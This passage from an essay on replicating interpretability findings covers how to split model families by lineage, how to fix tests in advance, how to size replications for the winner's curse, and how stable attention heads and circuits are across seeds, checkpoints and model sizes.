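Fine-tunes of a base model that is already in the discovery set have a similar problem. Suppose a survey covers ten families of 20 models each. The family averages of two unrelated quantities will have a correlation of at least 0.6, positive or negative, about 6.7% of the time, so roughly 670 of 10,000 unrelated features will correlate this strongly with the behaviour by chance. If half the variance in both the feature and the behaviour lies between families, such a feature has a correlation of about 0.3 with the behaviour across individual models.

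If the researchers put a random half of the models in the replication set, all ten families appear in both halves, and so does any chance correlation across families. A correlation of 0.3 among the 100 held-out models gives p = 0.002, so hundreds of irrelevant features could pass the replication test. If the researchers instead assign each whole family to one set or the other, the families in the replication set are new, and the expected correlation there for an irrelevant feature is zero. The test should then use the number of families as its sample size, rather than the number of models.

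A random split of Li and colleagues' parentheses classifiers made the training settings look like an excellent predictor of a model's rule, but they were nearly useless for predicting the rule of models trained with new settings. Marek and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping twins and other siblings in the same half of their sample.

A split by lineage should keep a base model in the same group as its fine-tunes, any merges that include it and any students distilled from it. Tests on weights can find undisclosed fine-tunes but not shared data or teachers. A merge of two families joins them into one group, and a popular teacher may join many families. If only a few groups remain, splitting the survey would produce two studies that are both too weak, so it is better to analyse all the models together, call the result preliminary and train new models for the replication.

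### What to fix in advance

Researchers have many opportunities to rescue a failed replication. Suppose they can look for the feature in three layers, summarise it in two ways and choose between two behaviour scores. If the 12 resulting tests were independent, at least one would reach p < 0.05 by chance 46% of the time. They should therefore settle the following before they measure anything in the replication set:

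- **Feature:** the exact SAE or probe, the prompts, the way of reducing activations to one number per model, the matching rule, and the treatment of models without a match.
- **Behaviour score:** the test items, the scoring method and the settings used to generate responses.
- **Direction:** whether more of the feature should go with more or less of the behaviour.
- **Threshold:** the regression, its covariates, and the p-value required after correcting for the number of features carried forward.
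- **Sample:** the number of runs, their lineages, and the rule for excluding failed runs.

A replication needs enough runs to allow for the winner's curse. In the earlier example of a scan with 100 runs, a feature with a true correlation of 0.3 had an average estimated correlation of 0.48 when detected. A one-sided test at p < 0.05 needs 26 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.48. But if the true correlation is 0.3, 26 runs give only a 44% chance, so a real association will probably fail to replicate. Raising the chance to 80% would take 68 runs, or about 125 if the researchers carry ten features forward and correct for all of them. Geneticists have the same problem, and the textbook chapter *Genome-Wide Association Studies* recommends that replication samples ideally be larger than the original.

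### One-back attention heads across seeds

Interpretability researchers have mostly checked whether a feature or mechanism reappears in other models, rather than whether its association with a behaviour does. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways parts of two models can correspond. The parts may do the same thing, appear at the same stage of training, occupy the same position, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy corresponding regions of weight space. A replication can succeed in one of these respects and fail in another.

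Trott tested two of them on 1-back attention heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token. For a text of n tokens, the score of head h is

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A_h(i, i − 1)

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the weight that the head at token i puts on the token before it, and the sum runs from i = 2 to n. The study covered nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints.

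In all four sizes, such heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Their position was less consistent, and in the smallest models, for instance, they tended to form in the third layer under some seeds and the fourth under others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, looking at attention heads that help work out the meaning of ambiguous words. The layer varied there too, according to Biderman and colleagues.

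In Trott's study, the learning curves of two models of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, but any two curves that rise once at about the same time will be highly correlated. The consistent timing is better evidence. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in the strongest 1-back score, so seed and size together can explain little of it. The head is therefore a reliable marker of training progress, but it varies too little across seeds to be a good candidate for an association study. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

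### Circuits across checkpoints and sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task used the sentence about Mary and John from the GPT-2 ablation example. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

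The algorithm was more stable than the heads that carried it out. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the correct name after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues then measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step of the circuit. These shares stayed fairly constant and were generally above 50%, including in larger models.

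Copy-suppression heads, which make repeated words less likely, hurt performance on this task in the model where researchers first described the circuit, but helped in Pythia. In an association study, a researcher who tested only for the presence of these heads would have counted this as a successful replication. Also checking that their effect had the same direction in both models would have revealed the reversal.

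Tigges and colleagues replicated their findings at a new scale but not in a new lineage, since the models share a dataset and a design, and they did not compare seeds. They also report correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between a model's size and the size of its circuit. However, Pythia has only six sizes in the range studied, and a correlation of 0.72 across six models gives p = 0.11. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may be less consistent on harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution.

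### Attention heads in repeated training runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of stability across seeds in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained small language models in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for each configuration of two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each configuration of 12 layers. For every head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other run, then averaged these similarities.

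In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.7 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. Even 0.7 may overstate the heads' stability, because the best match among several candidates will look fairly similar by chance. In deeper layers, the unstable heads also tended to be the more influential ones in their layer, so researchers can't ignore them. Training with a different form of weight decay made heads considerably more stable, so whether a finding about a head can replicate depends partly on how the models were trained.

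Other researchers have started to replicate published work on circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites the company Goodfire's 2025 replication of circuit tracing, a method for mapping how features influence each other. The tasks in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) include rediscovering several known circuits. Such work is valuable because it tests methods and code, but it doesn't provide a second sample of training runs.

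Li and colleagues come closer with two studies, one of 270 classifiers and one of 79 language models, that both link attention heads to the rule a model follows. By the genetic criteria, however, the second study doesn't replicate the first, because it tests a different feature and a different behaviour. No second laboratory seems to have run a preregistered replication of one feature's association with one behaviour in a new lineage yet.

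Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers can be confident in a link once they have confirmed it throughout training and across different settings. Their example of success is induction heads, although the retraining experiments qualify this. Class-selective neurons offer a different warning, because they reappear reliably across networks even where they are no longer useful. Biderman and colleagues also want explanations to go beyond agreement on familiar data and predict how a model will behave on new kinds of input where a shortcut no longer works.

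### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Nobody will train a frontier model 68 times to replicate one association. Trott argues that this makes generalisation hard to study but no less important, and points to open collections of models such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Replication is also becoming feasible for somewhat larger models. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity* describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters and variants that differ only in their seed, data order or subset of the data. The models' outputs differed but became more similar as training went on.

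For the largest models, researchers will have to accept other evidence. The NCI–NHGRI group allowed laboratory findings to support an association with a rare disease when there are no more patients to study. Similarly, researchers can ablate or steer the feature in the large model. They can also use small runs to predict whether a large model will show more or less of a behaviour than its size would suggest. A single correct prediction is weak evidence, because guessing would succeed half the time. Guessing correctly for five unrelated large models would happen only once in 32 times.

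Small models may still mislead. Tigges and colleagues' results are encouraging up to 2.8 billion parameters, but Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered less in models with more than a billion. Researchers can at least test for a trend by training several seeds at each of several sizes and fitting

y = aₛ + b·x + c·x·log N + error

where aₛ is a separate intercept for each size and N is the number of parameters. If c is close to zero over a wide range of sizes, extrapolation is more reasonable. If it isn't, the association may vanish or reverse in larger models. Trott's models span a factor of only about 30 in size, and frontier models are far beyond the top of that range.

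### Findings about one deployed model

Some researchers only want to understand one widely used model. Trott calls such work idiographic, as opposed to nomothetic work, which looks for general rules. To test whether the model uses a certain feature when it refuses a request, researchers need many prompts and a few careful interventions. Other training runs are irrelevant to that question, so the study should not be required to include them.

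But developers update their models, and a company that builds a monitor around a feature will want it to work in the next version. Trott quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if features mostly did not carry over between models, researchers would have to focus on a few important ones "and hope they stop changing every year". Automated tools might solve this by searching each new model from scratch, but Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences. Fresh searches also have a statistical drawback, because each involves thousands of new tests, whereas a feature that has already replicated in several lineages can be tested on its own.
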